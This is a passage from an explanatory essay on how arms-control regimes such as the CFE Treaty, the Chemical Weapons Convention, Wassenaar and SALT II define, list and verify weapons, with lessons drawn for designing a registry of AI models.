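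A second set of lists names the exceptions. Armies commonly build command posts, ambulances, repair vehicles and missile carriers on the hull of a troop carrier so that the vehicles can share spare parts. The treaty calls many of these vehicles look-alikes. A look-alike must have the same chassis as a troop carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resemble it from outside. It must have no gun of 20 mm or more, and its interior must be built or modified so that it cannot carry a combat infantry squad. It must also be on the look-alike list. A version of a listed troop carrier that is missing from that list counts as a troop carrier, even if it has no room for troops.

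Look-alikes did not count toward a state's limits, but the state still had to report them. The treaty had similar lists for primary trainer aircraft and unarmed transport helicopters.

At signature, each state gave the others technical data and photographs of its own equipment, showing the front, the top and one side of a representative vehicle of each type. For a tank, the data included the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. The photographs had to be black and white and 13 by 18 centimetres, with the vehicle filling at least 80 percent of the frame in one direction and a measuring rod marked in half-metres beside it. For look-alikes, the state also had to supply a picture of the interior showing the feature that set the vehicle apart from a troop carrier. Each state was responsible only for its own data and did not vouch for anyone else's by signing the lists.

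Finally, when a new type, or a new version of a listed type, entered service in the treaty area, the protocol required its owner to notify every other party and supply the same data and photographs. The parties then had to begin updating the lists within 60 days. Updates did not count as amendments to the treaty, so they did not need to go back to national parliaments.

### One hull on three lists

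The YPR-765, a tracked vehicle that the Dutch army used, appears on the troop-carrier, infantry fighting vehicle or look-alike list, depending on the version.

| Vehicle | Status under the treaty | Did it use up the allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| YPR-765 with a 25 mm cannon | Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Yes |
| Basic YPR-765 troop carrier | Armoured personnel carrier | Yes |
| YPR-765 CP (command post) | Look-alike | No |
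| A new command version, not yet on the look-alike list | Armoured personnel carrier | Yes |
| YPR-765 ambulance | Exempt, because of the Geneva Convention's protection for ambulances | No |

Inspectors visiting a base might be shown ten YPR-765s, three of which the escort officers declare to be command posts. From a distance all ten look much the same. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, the inspectors may have the doors and hatches of the three vehicles opened and look in from outside. They need to establish whether a combat infantry squad could ride in the back. In a command post they would expect to find radios, map boards and a few seats in place of the benches, and they can compare what they see with the interior photograph that the Netherlands supplied.

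The escorts may cover sensitive equipment, which in a command vehicle is likely to be the radios, so the inspectors may see a covered shape filling the space where soldiers would sit. That is usually enough to confirm that the vehicle is not a troop carrier, because the test is whether it has room for a squad. The inspectors don't need to learn anything about its communications.

AI developers will often want the same arrangement, with an outsider checking for one ability without seeing the rest of the system. But a model has no visible feature like the missing bench to show an inspector that the ability is absent.

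### The MT-LB

The hardest bargaining over a single type concerned the Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle that could carry infantry but that the Soviet army mostly used to tow anti-tank guns. The Soviet Union had 10,200 of them in the treaty area. Counting them all would have used up just over half of the 20,000 armoured combat vehicles it was allowed. Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to exclude the MT-LB, while the NATO states considered it a troop carrier because it had seats for infantry.

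Under the compromise, an MT-LB counted unless its owner had modified it into a look-alike by removing the infantry seats on the left-hand side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor in at least six places. The Soviet Union then reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs were unmodified when it signed, so nearly 9,000 vehicles stayed out of the count without anyone scrapping them.

A modified MT-LB could still carry some soldiers, since the seats on the other side remained. The treaty allowed this because its test was whether a full squad would fit, but it does not define how many soldiers make a squad. The UN Register uses a threshold of four soldiers, which is easier to apply but would also count a command vehicle with seats for four infantry soldiers.

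### Tanks that belonged to the navy

The lists settled most questions about how to identify vehicles, but in the worst dispute of the treaty's first year, everyone agreed on what the vehicles were.

When the parties exchanged figures on their forces at signature, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and other items the treaty limited. They belonged to its naval infantry (marines), coastal defence forces, the Strategic Rocket Forces that operated its nuclear missiles, civil defence units, a paramilitary training organisation and internal security troops. The Soviet Union later accepted that some of these counted, but its corrected figures still left out almost 5,500, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, which the US administration prepared for the Senate.

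According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Soviet Union argued that tanks in naval units were part of the navy and so outside the limits, because the treaty excluded naval forces. The other 21 signatories rejected this, citing Article III, which counts all tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in the treaty area unless they fall under one of seven exceptions. These include equipment still in the factory, museum pieces and vehicles awaiting export, but none mentions naval infantry or coastal defence.

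The text gave the other 21 parties a much stronger case, but they could not outvote the Soviet Union, and the dispute held up the whole treaty. In its answers, published as *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*, the US administration said it knew of only one other party, Czechoslovakia, whose parliament had considered the treaty. It understood that the Czechoslovak president would not complete ratification until the parties had resolved the dispute.

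After months of talks between Washington and Moscow, the 22 states met in Vienna on 14 June 1991 and adopted a settlement in the form of legally binding statements. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) capped the disputed forces at these levels:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
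| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The Soviet Union kept the equipment of its coastal and naval units but had to cut the same number of items from its total holdings: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 guns. Its overall limit of 13,150 tanks would include those in the coastal and naval units, so if these units held their full 933, the rest of the Soviet forces in the area could have no more than 12,217. In practice, this was the result the 21 had argued for.

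The Soviet Union gained too, because it could carry out half of the cuts in tanks and guns by moving the weapons east of the Urals and destroying an equal number there, where foreign inspectors had no right to watch. It agreed to make 467 of the 933 tank cuts in Europe. It could also meet 753 of the 1,725 cuts in armoured vehicles by turning MT-LBs into look-alikes with the welded racks. The rocket forces' troop carriers stayed outside the limits, on the ground that these units used them for internal security.

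Neither side had to give up its reading of Article III. The drafters referred throughout to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" so that Moscow would not have to concede that the treaty limited the disputed equipment. To settle future cases, they added a separate clause under which all such equipment based on land in the area counts "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or one of its associated statements specifically exempts it.

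### What an item is and who holds it

Article II defines equipment by physical characteristics, such as a tank's weight and gun, which are the same whether the tank belongs to the marines or the army. The Soviet reading would have added a second test based on who held the tank, and an army can change that on paper.

The treaty sometimes decided whether a vehicle counted by who held it. Armoured combat vehicles and some attack helicopters didn't count if they belonged to organisations "designed and structured" for internal security in peacetime, such as armed police. Governments have good reasons to give such forces armoured vehicles, and neighbours don't fear a surprise attack by police. Tanks and artillery had no such exemption, so a state could not keep tanks out of the count by assigning them to its interior ministry. The existing-types lists omitted France's VBC-90, a heavy armament combat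 vehicle, because only French paramilitary forces used it, but France still had to report it.

Whether the treaty counted an item also depended on where it was. Before signature the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, partly because it was withdrawing from Eastern Europe anyway and partly, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded, to avoid having to destroy them. US officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the committee put the final figure at about 23,000. A better definition of a tank would not have changed this. The other states had to rely on a separate Soviet pledge, politically but not legally binding, to eliminate at least 14,500 of the withdrawn weapons.

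A reportable capability depends on what a system is, or at least on what it can do. Rules for an AI registry could easily make reporting depend on who holds the system as well, for instance by exempting models that belong to universities or that a company uses only internally. Each exemption may be sensible, but a company could then pass a model to a university partner or keep its most capable system for its own staff. Reassigning a model would be even easier than reassigning a tank regiment, since the company could keep a copy. The 1991 clause suggests that safer rules would count every system with the capability, whoever holds it, and spell out each exception in law.

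### Who settled disagreements

The treaty's Joint Consultative Group, on which every party had a seat, met in Vienna at least twice a year to resolve questions of interpretation, hear complaints about compliance and update the existing-types lists. Like the expert groups that review the UN Register, it decided by consensus.

The White House's letter to the Senate describes what would happen if a state fielded a vehicle that looked new and did not report it. Another party could raise the matter in the group, and the owner would have to explain why it had not reported the vehicle. If the explanation satisfied the others, the matter would end. If it did not, the group could not rule against the owner, and the other parties could only take steps the treaty or international law already allowed, including withdrawal in a serious enough case.

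The treaty's Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, so it could interpret the treaty only in ways that the owner of the disputed equipment would accept. This worked for small technical matters, where every party wanted an answer and none cared much what it was. The naval infantry dispute was too large for the group to settle, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the solution between themselves. A national AI regulator would be in a stronger position, because it could decide over the developer's objection that a model has a reportable capability, and the developer would have to go to court to challenge the decision. An international AI registry run by consensus would have the same weakness as the group.

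### What inspectors could reach

Inspections did much to enforce the definitions, because a state that misdescribed its vehicles risked being found out. Inspectors could visit declared sites, the bases and depots where a state reported holding equipment limited by the treaty, and the host could not refuse. The inspecting state named the site only after its team had arrived in the country, which left little time to move vehicles. Each state had to accept a yearly quota of visits, set at 10 to 20 percent of its units and facilities that qualified for inspection.

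Elsewhere, a state could request a challenge inspection of an area it chose. The host could refuse if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty. States could not refuse inspections of the destruction of weapons, or of the aircraft and helicopters they removed from the count by disarming them, and these inspections had no quota.

Inspectors had less access to units that held only look-alikes. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a unit had to hold treaty-limited equipment to qualify for inspections that its host could not refuse. A battalion with only command posts and repair vehicles did not qualify, although a state hiding troop carriers might well declare them as command or repair vehicles. Inspectors could visit such a battalion through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse, or if it shared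 a base with a unit that did qualify. The same was true of naval infantry, whose tanks counted after 1991 but whose bases stayed off the list of declared sites.

An exemption in an AI registry could have the same effect. If developers had to open only their registered models to testing, a model they wrongly classed as exempt would not undergo the tests that could expose the mistake.

### How the lists aged

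The 1990 lists were accurate when the parties signed them, but every new vehicle made them less complete. The rule on versions slowed this down. A new version of a listed tank counted automatically, and a new command vehicle on a listed troop carrier's hull counted until the parties agreed to add it to the look-alikes. The owner therefore had a reason to supply the photographs and ask for an update promptly. A completely new type was harder to handle because its owner had to announce it, but it still counted if it met the definitions in Article II, even if the list did not name it.

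A list of AI models would become outdated much faster than a list of 21 tanks, but the same default would help. If every fine-tuned version of a registered model counted as that model until the registrar exempted it, a developer could not remove a model from the registry by renaming it, and the registrar would have to examine only versions for which someone sought an exemption.

Adding a weapon that fitted none of the five categories required an amendment, not just an update, and every party had to ratify it. *Conventional Arms Control in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (Lunn 2013) describes how armies moved from the heavy armour that the treaty was written to count towards lighter, more mobile forces with precision weapons and better communications. A brigade that gained precision-guided shells and a modern communications network could become far more dangerous while its entries in the annual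 exchange stayed the same, because the treaty counted guns and vehicles by calibre, weight and role.

In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version of the treaty, which replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones, but no NATO member ratified it. Russia suspended its implementation of the original treaty in December 2007, and NATO states stopped applying it to Russia in 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Russia had come to see the inspections as too intrusive and tried to frustrate them. The lists depended on each state to declare its own new equipment, and after 2007 Russia, which had the largest holdings, no longer took part.

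## Items with both civilian and military uses

Hardly anyone except armies bought the equipment on the CFE Treaty's lists, so its negotiators argued about which military job a vehicle did. Dual-use items raise a different problem because they also have civilian uses. An air force may refuel its fighters from a converted airliner, and ink makers use a chemical that can also be made into mustard gas. A register that covered all such items would fill up with harmless trade, but one that left them all out would miss some that matter in war.

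The UN Register mostly excludes dual-use items. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its intended purpose and adds lists of chemicals and quantity limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls rely on technical descriptions and performance limits.

### Tankers, transports and command aircraft

A force multiplier is equipment that makes other weapons more effective, such as an airborne command post. Force projection equipment, such as a tanker aircraft, lets armed forces fight further from home. The UN Register leaves out most equipment of both kinds.

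Suppose a state imports 24 strike fighters that can attack targets up to 1,000 km away, along with six tankers to refuel them in flight. Its return to the register lists the 24 fighters as combat aircraft but omits the tankers. A neighbour whose capital is 1,500 km away therefore cannot tell from the return that the fighters, with refuelling, can reach its capital.

The technical panel of 1992 had foreseen that states might want to add categories. According to Holtom (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, one reason it gave for adding them was that a weapon outside the existing categories could be destabilising. It also wanted any change to preserve the "widest possible participation". Supporters of adding force multipliers could cite the risk of destabilisation, while opponents could cite the need for wide participation.

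The 2003 group of experts considered adding tankers, transports, aircraft for commanding troops and several kinds of support vehicle. The case for adding them, according to the group's report to the United Nations, was that technology and military doctrine had changed how wars are fought, and that the seven categories did not meet some regions' security concerns. Members disagreed about whether such systems belonged in the Register at all, partly because their armed forces were at different levels of development. They also asked whether the additions would blur the Register's focus or reduce participation, and noted that some would require new category titles. For example, the title "attack helicopters" would not fit a category that included transport helicopters.

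Similar proposals returned in 2016 with draft wording, according to the United Nations report on that review. The last column of this table lists some civilian equipment with comparable functions.

| Category | Proposed additions, 2016 | Civilian equipment that does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured combat vehicles | Vehicles for reconnaissance, command or electronic warfare; recovery vehicles, tank transporters, bridge-layers and amphibious vehicles | Heavy-haulage lorries, breakdown trucks |
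| Combat aircraft | Aircraft for reconnaissance, command of troops, electronic warfare, refuelling or airdrops | Survey aircraft, cargo planes that drop food aid |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters for reconnaissance, target acquisition, communications, command, electronic warfare, mine-laying or carrying troops | Rescue helicopters, helicopters that serve oil rigs |

The argument that the Register should cover only weapons indispensable to offensive operations is a weaker reason to exclude tanker aircraft than to exclude rifles, because an air force may be unable to strike a distant target without tankers.

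The objection about focus is stronger for some items than for others. A tanker aircraft has a refuelling boom or hoses that are visible in photographs, and few states buy any, so reporting tankers would add little paperwork. But nearly every large military transport plane can drop cargo by parachute, and nearly every medium-sized helicopter can carry troops. The draft used the Register's usual phrase, "designed, equipped or modified", which works for combat aircraft because few civilian aircraft are designed to drop bombs. The phrase would do little to distinguish a troop carrier from a helicopter that takes workers to an oil rig. Because the draft put refuelling and airdrops in the same sentence, an expert who wanted only tankers reported would have had to split the proposal.

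The present line is also uneven. Because the minimum calibre is 12.5 mm, an armoured command vehicle with a built-in 12.7 mm machine gun is reportable, but the same vehicle without the gun is not, unless it can carry four infantry soldiers. Its radios, which make other forces more effective, do not affect whether it is reportable.

The 2016 group passed the proposals to its successor. By the time the 2024–2025 group met, the General Assembly had asked for a study of how the Register's scope affects participation, according to UNODA. In February 2025 the group was again reviewing force multipliers, according to Holtom, and by the British account it remained divided. After more than twenty years of discussion, none of them have been added to the Register.

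Omitting an item matters least when other sources reveal it. Journalists and plane enthusiasts photograph tanker aircraft, so a neighbouring country can often learn about them without the Register. An AI registry that listed only models would omit scaffolds, which can greatly increase what a model can do and consist mostly of ordinary business software. Outsiders would have no comparable way to learn about scaffolds.

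### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans a whole class of weapon, so its drafters could not leave out chemicals that industry also needs. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water, but the German army used it as a poison gas in 1915. Article II therefore counts all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

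The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities of the chemical are consistent with the stated purpose. Inspectors can check this even though they cannot observe intentions. For example, they can ask why a dye factory that uses two tonnes of an ingredient each year has forty tonnes in its warehouse.

The Convention then adds three lists, called schedules. It also sets yearly quantities for each laboratory or plant site, above which governments must declare what their industries do.

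| Schedule | Chemicals listed | Examples | Declaration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | From 100 grams for medical or research work; no state may hold more than one tonne in total |
| 2 | Those that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne, depending on the chemical |
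| 3 | Those that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Above 30 tonnes |
| None | Most other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

An item's purpose determines whether it is a weapon, while the schedules and quantities determine what a government must report about its industry. The following cases show how an item can meet one test but not the other.

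| Case | Must industry activity be declared? | Is it a chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| An ink maker uses 800 kg of thiodiglycol a year | No | No |
| The ink maker uses three tonnes a year | Yes | No |
| The ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year | Yes, and the site is open to routine inspection | No |
| An armed group keeps 50 kg to make mustard gas | No | Yes |
| A water company stores 500 tonnes of chlorine | No | No |
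| An air force fills barrels with chlorine to drop on a town | No | Yes |

In 2016, investigators from the UN and the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on the towns of Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's schedules, but Article II covered the attacks because the forces used it as a weapon.

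The system is weakest where a small quantity is enough to do harm. The armed group's 50 kg would never appear in a declaration, so somebody would have to find it another way. A party that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. A broad purpose test gives a state a legal basis for accusing another, but the state still has to find evidence.

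### The Novichok amendment

The schedules also go out of date. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

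Specialists knew about Novichoks before 2018. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in 2013 that they had too little information to comment on the agents, and no Chemical Weapons Convention schedule listed them in 2018.

The Salisbury attack was still a use of chemical weapons under Article II, and OPCW experts came at Britain's request and confirmed which substance the attackers had used. The gap was in the declaration rules, which required a laboratory to be declared if it made a few hundred grams of sarin to test protective clothing, but not if it made the same amount of a Novichok for that purpose.

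The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, so parliaments don't have to ratify each one. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, recommended the proposal in January 2019. It would have passed if no party had objected within 90 days, but Russia objected after the Council did not endorse Russia's own list of agents in February. Both proposals then went to the annual conference of all parties. Russia shortened its list, and the conference adopted the two proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

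This was the first change to the schedules since the Convention entered into force. It came 27 months after the attack, which is fast for a treaty with 193 parties, but 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. The publication of the agents' structures had not prompted a change, and states acted only after the attack, which killed Dawn Sturgess, a British woman who came into contact with the discarded agent. The dispute over whose proposal would pass also shows that a state can use even a technical procedure to bargain.

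The parties listed families of related molecules, so that a chemist could not avoid the schedule by changing one small part of a named compound. But on 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. The OPCW reported that October that the substance resembled the newly listed chemicals in structure but was not on the schedules. The purpose test again covered the unlisted substance.

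### Computer speed

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 members, keeps one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods. Members agree on the lists by consensus and write them into their own law. Listing an item does not ban it, but an exporter usually needs a licence from its government, which can refuse.

For computers, the members chose a speed threshold. People use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes, but also to forecast the weather and run banks. Speed was an attractive measure because a manufacturer could calculate it from the design, without asking what a customer would do with the machine.

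The difficulty was that ordinary computers kept passing the limit. In 1999 Apple made a television advertisement out of the problem by showing army tanks around its new desktop computer, which was fast enough to fall under US export rules. The US government raised its limits repeatedly:

| Date | Licence needed above | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | MTOPS |
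| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | MTOPS |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | MTOPS |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 | Weighted teraflops |
| May 2015 | 12.5 | Weighted teraflops |
| September 2016 | 16 | Weighted teraflops |
| October 2018 | 29 | Weighted teraflops |
| 2023 | 70 | Weighted teraflops |

MTOPS means millions of theoretical operations per second. The figures up to 2002 are the US limits for a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. Until August 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers in those countries, and military buyers had lower limits. The later figures are the Wassenaar list limits as the United States adopted them. Between 1996 and 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Under the newer unit it rose 93-fold in 17 years.

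A 1997 law required the president to notify Congress and wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect for the group of countries that included China. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Computer speeds were doubling in little more than a year, so a manufacturer could design a machine that was not legal to sell freely when the government announced a higher limit but was legal by the time it shipped.

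No speed limit separated computers that could help to build a bomb from those that could not, because American scientists had designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s on computers far slower than a 1990s desktop. The limits depended on which computers were still rare enough to control. Buyers could also connect several uncontrolled machines to work on one problem. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system for controlling high-performance computers was ineffective.

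The members answered part of the criticism with a better formula. The newer unit, called adjusted peak performance, adds up the speeds of a machine's processors after weighting each by type:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

A computer's score, in weighted teraflops, is the sum of W × R over all its processors. R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A machine with 100 non-vector processors, each with a peak speed of 0.1 trillion calculations per second, scores 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3. A machine with 100 vector processors of the same speed scores 9. Under a limit of 8, an exporter would need a licence only for the second machine, although both have the same peak speed.

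The weights reflected what mattered for scientific simulation in 2005, and they suit AI badly. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the formula doesn't count, so a chip can have a modest score and still be excellent for AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department therefore wrote separate limits for AI chips, based on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version with the data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the rule. A year later the department dropped the link speed test and added a test of processing power relative to the chip's size.

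Like the 1996 computer limit, a training-compute threshold for AI models is easy to calculate and measures scale instead of harm. The Wassenaar record suggests that officials would have to revise it often, and that each revision would raise the question of what the old threshold had protected.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry that described software by what it does. Journalists and researchers had reported that companies in Europe were selling spyware to governments, which used it against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

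The members meant to cover the companies' products, so they controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the spyware itself, because a government with an infected laptop would then have needed a licence to carry it abroad.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher usually writes a small program that gets past a device's protections and makes the device run outside instructions. Such a program closely matches the definition. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and colleagues argued in 2014 that defenders and attackers use the same techniques, so a definition based on technique could not separate them.

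The dispute sharpened on 20 May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entry. The proposal received almost 300 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws with one another and with outside researchers. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws that manufacturers can then repair. The department did not put the proposal into force, and in March 2016 it said the United States would ask the other members to remove the control on technology.

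The members kept the control on intrusion software, but in December 2017 they exempted "vulnerability disclosure", meaning sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response", meaning sharing information about an attack with the people dealing with it. They also narrowed the wording on systems that operate intrusion software to those used for "command and control". The table shows how these changes affect some typical exports.

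| Export | Under the 2013 text | Under the 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| A console for planting spyware on phones and controlling it | Controlled | Controlled |
| Working attack instructions that a researcher sends to the phone's maker so that it can fix the flaw | Controlled | Exempt |
| The same instructions, sold to a broker abroad | Controlled | Controlled |
| The same instructions, published for anyone to read | Exempt, as public information | Exempt, as public information |

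The second and third rows concern identical files. Their status now depends on who receives them and why, because the members repaired the technical definition by adding a purpose test. An investigator can check who received the files, but an exporter can give a false reason for the transfer.

The United States published its revised rule in October 2021, with a new licence exception for most cybersecurity exports. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed on the entry. European Union states had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014, but companies there could still sell controlled items under licence. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company whose products helped to prompt the entry, a general licence to export its spyware, and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers.

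### What each method would need from an AI registry

A purpose test needs observable evidence of the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantities, and the 2017 Wassenaar text uses recipients. Quantity is of little help with an AI model, because one copy of the weights can serve a defender or an attacker. Recipients are more promising where a company sells access, because the company can record who uses the model and for what. No such record exists for open weights, and a statement of purpose would only describe how the developer hopes the model will be used.

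A list stays current only if officials can update it faster than the technology changes. Chemists had produced only a few families of nerve agent in eighty years, yet the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still took more than two years to add one after an attack. New AI models appear far more often than new families of nerve agent. Listing families of models would keep a registry current for longer, as it did for Novichoks, but a registrar would have to decide which models are closely related enough to share an entry.

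A performance measure needs to keep rising with the danger as technology improves. Computer speed was easy to calculate but did not meet this requirement. A direct measure of what an AI system can do, such as how many real security flaws it finds, would track the danger more closely. However, the result depends on how well testers elicit the system's abilities, a problem that computer makers did not have in 1996.

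Relying on a list, a quantity limit or a broad definition alone would be riskier than combining them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list the agents used against Skripal and Navalny, and its quantity limits would not have caught either poisoning. Both were still violations because the drafters put a broad definition of chemical weapons in Article II and used the lists for declarations.

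## Weapons that could be upgraded or converted back

Purpose tests and speed limits mostly apply to an item in its present state, but some weapons could quickly be modified to become more dangerous. If an air force disconnects a bomber's nuclear wiring, the bomber cannot release a nuclear weapon, but the mechanics who disconnected the wiring may be able to reconnect it. Such an aircraft has a latent capability, meaning something an item cannot do now but could do after a modification its owner can make.

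If a treaty ignored latent capability, a state could keep any number of uncounted weapons that needed only minor work before use. Counting every possible modification would include airliners, because a large transport plane can carry bombs after enough work. Negotiators have used four rules to draw a line between these extremes. Under verified removal, an item stops counting once its owner has taken out the relevant parts and other states have had a chance to check. A visible-difference rule exempts items that look different from the counted ones. An attribution rule counts every item of a type at the level that one item of that type has shown. A potential-performance rule counts what a design could do with a different load, even if nobody has tried it.

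### Disarmed trainers and helicopters

A state with more combat aircraft than the CFE Treaty allowed could destroy the excess. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, one way was to cut the fuselage into three parts, away from the factory joints, so that nobody could bolt it together again. For some aircraft, the state could instead remove the weapon fittings and keep the aircraft flying.

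One group was combat-capable trainers, the two-seat versions of fighters and bombers in which pilots learn to fly a particular type. The treaty did not define the term. According to the US administration's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the negotiators broadly agreed that two-seat versions of single-seat aircraft could qualify, and then named seven models, all Soviet designs. NATO air forces also had two-seaters, such as the training version of the F-16, but considered them too useful in combat to disarm.

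The other group was multi-purpose attack helicopters, which can fire guided weapons but also do other jobs. Owners could convert these to "combat support" helicopters, which did not count. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache, always counted, whatever equipment their owners removed. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* sets the terms for trainers, and its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* sets them for helicopters.

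| | Combat-capable trainers | Multi-purpose attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft | Seven named models, on a list that states could not extend | Any type on the multi-purpose list |
| Limit on numbers | 550 for each state, including at most 130 MiG-25Us | None |
| Parts to remove | Weapon mountings, weapon controls, aiming equipment, and electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems | Mountings for guided weapons, and the systems that aim and fire them |
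| Wiring | Remove it, or cut out sections where removal is impractical | Remove it |
| Weapons it could keep | None | Unguided ones |

For both groups, the owner had to give the other parties at least 42 days' notice before converting the first aircraft of a model. The notice included a diagram of the weapon systems, a list of the parts to be removed, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. The owner then did the work in private, using any method it chose, and other states could inspect only the finished aircraft. The aircraft was no longer counted if no state reported an "ambiguity" within 30 days of the notice that certification was complete.

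If a state did report one, the aircraft still counted until the parties resolved the matter. The US commentary on the helicopter rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, points out that a single state could therefore "unilaterally delay and even prevent certification". The owner's only recourse was the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus.

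An air force that kept the removed mountings could in principle refit them, but several features of the rules made this less worrying. Certified aircraft remained open to inspection, and each converted helicopter had to carry its original serial number, permanently stamped into the main frame, so that inspectors could recognise it years later. The trainers were old designs with limited combat value. Their number was also limited, so a state that secretly rearmed all 550 would have added only about a tenth to the 5,150 combat aircraft the treaty allowed any one state.

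The Soviet Union had versions of its Mi-24 attack helicopter equipped for reconnaissance or for sampling contaminated air and soil. The treaty exempted up to 100 of them and counted any beyond that as attack helicopters, regardless of their equipment.

The number of Russian combat aircraft in the treaty area fell from 4,624 in July 1992 to 2,986 in November 1995, and the number of attack helicopters fell from 1,005 to 826, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The totals do not separate aircraft that Russia disarmed from those it destroyed or moved, so they do not show how much the conversion rules contributed to the decline.

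### Differences that a satellite could see

Inspectors could look inside a CFE helicopter, but the United States and the Soviet Union had no such access to each other's nuclear bombers in the 1970s. Their *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), usually called SALT II, relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, for verification. From 1981 it would have allowed each side 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, or bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it.

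Satellite photographs of a bomber don't show whether it has the electronics to launch a cruise missile. SALT II therefore counted every bomber of a type against the treaty's limit of 1,320 if a state equipped one of them for long-range cruise missiles, unless the others had observable differences.

The treaty set two standards for those differences. For most aircraft, the difference had to be "functionally related", meaning that it indicated the aircraft could not do the job in question. The Soviet Union, for example, had 31 tankers of the same Myasishchev type as one of its bombers, and promised to alter them so that outsiders could see they were unable to bomb. It was to do this within six months of the treaty entering into force, which never happened. A lower standard applied to cruise missiles on existing types of heavy bomber, such as the American B-52, where any external feature that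 distinguished bombers equipped for the missiles from those that were not was enough.

The US Air Force chose strakelets, curved fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage, and planned to fit them to the B-52Gs it converted to carry cruise missiles. By late 1981, the plan covered 105 of its 172 B-52Gs. Without the strakelets, converting the first bomber would have made all 172 count, including the 67 that could not launch the missiles.

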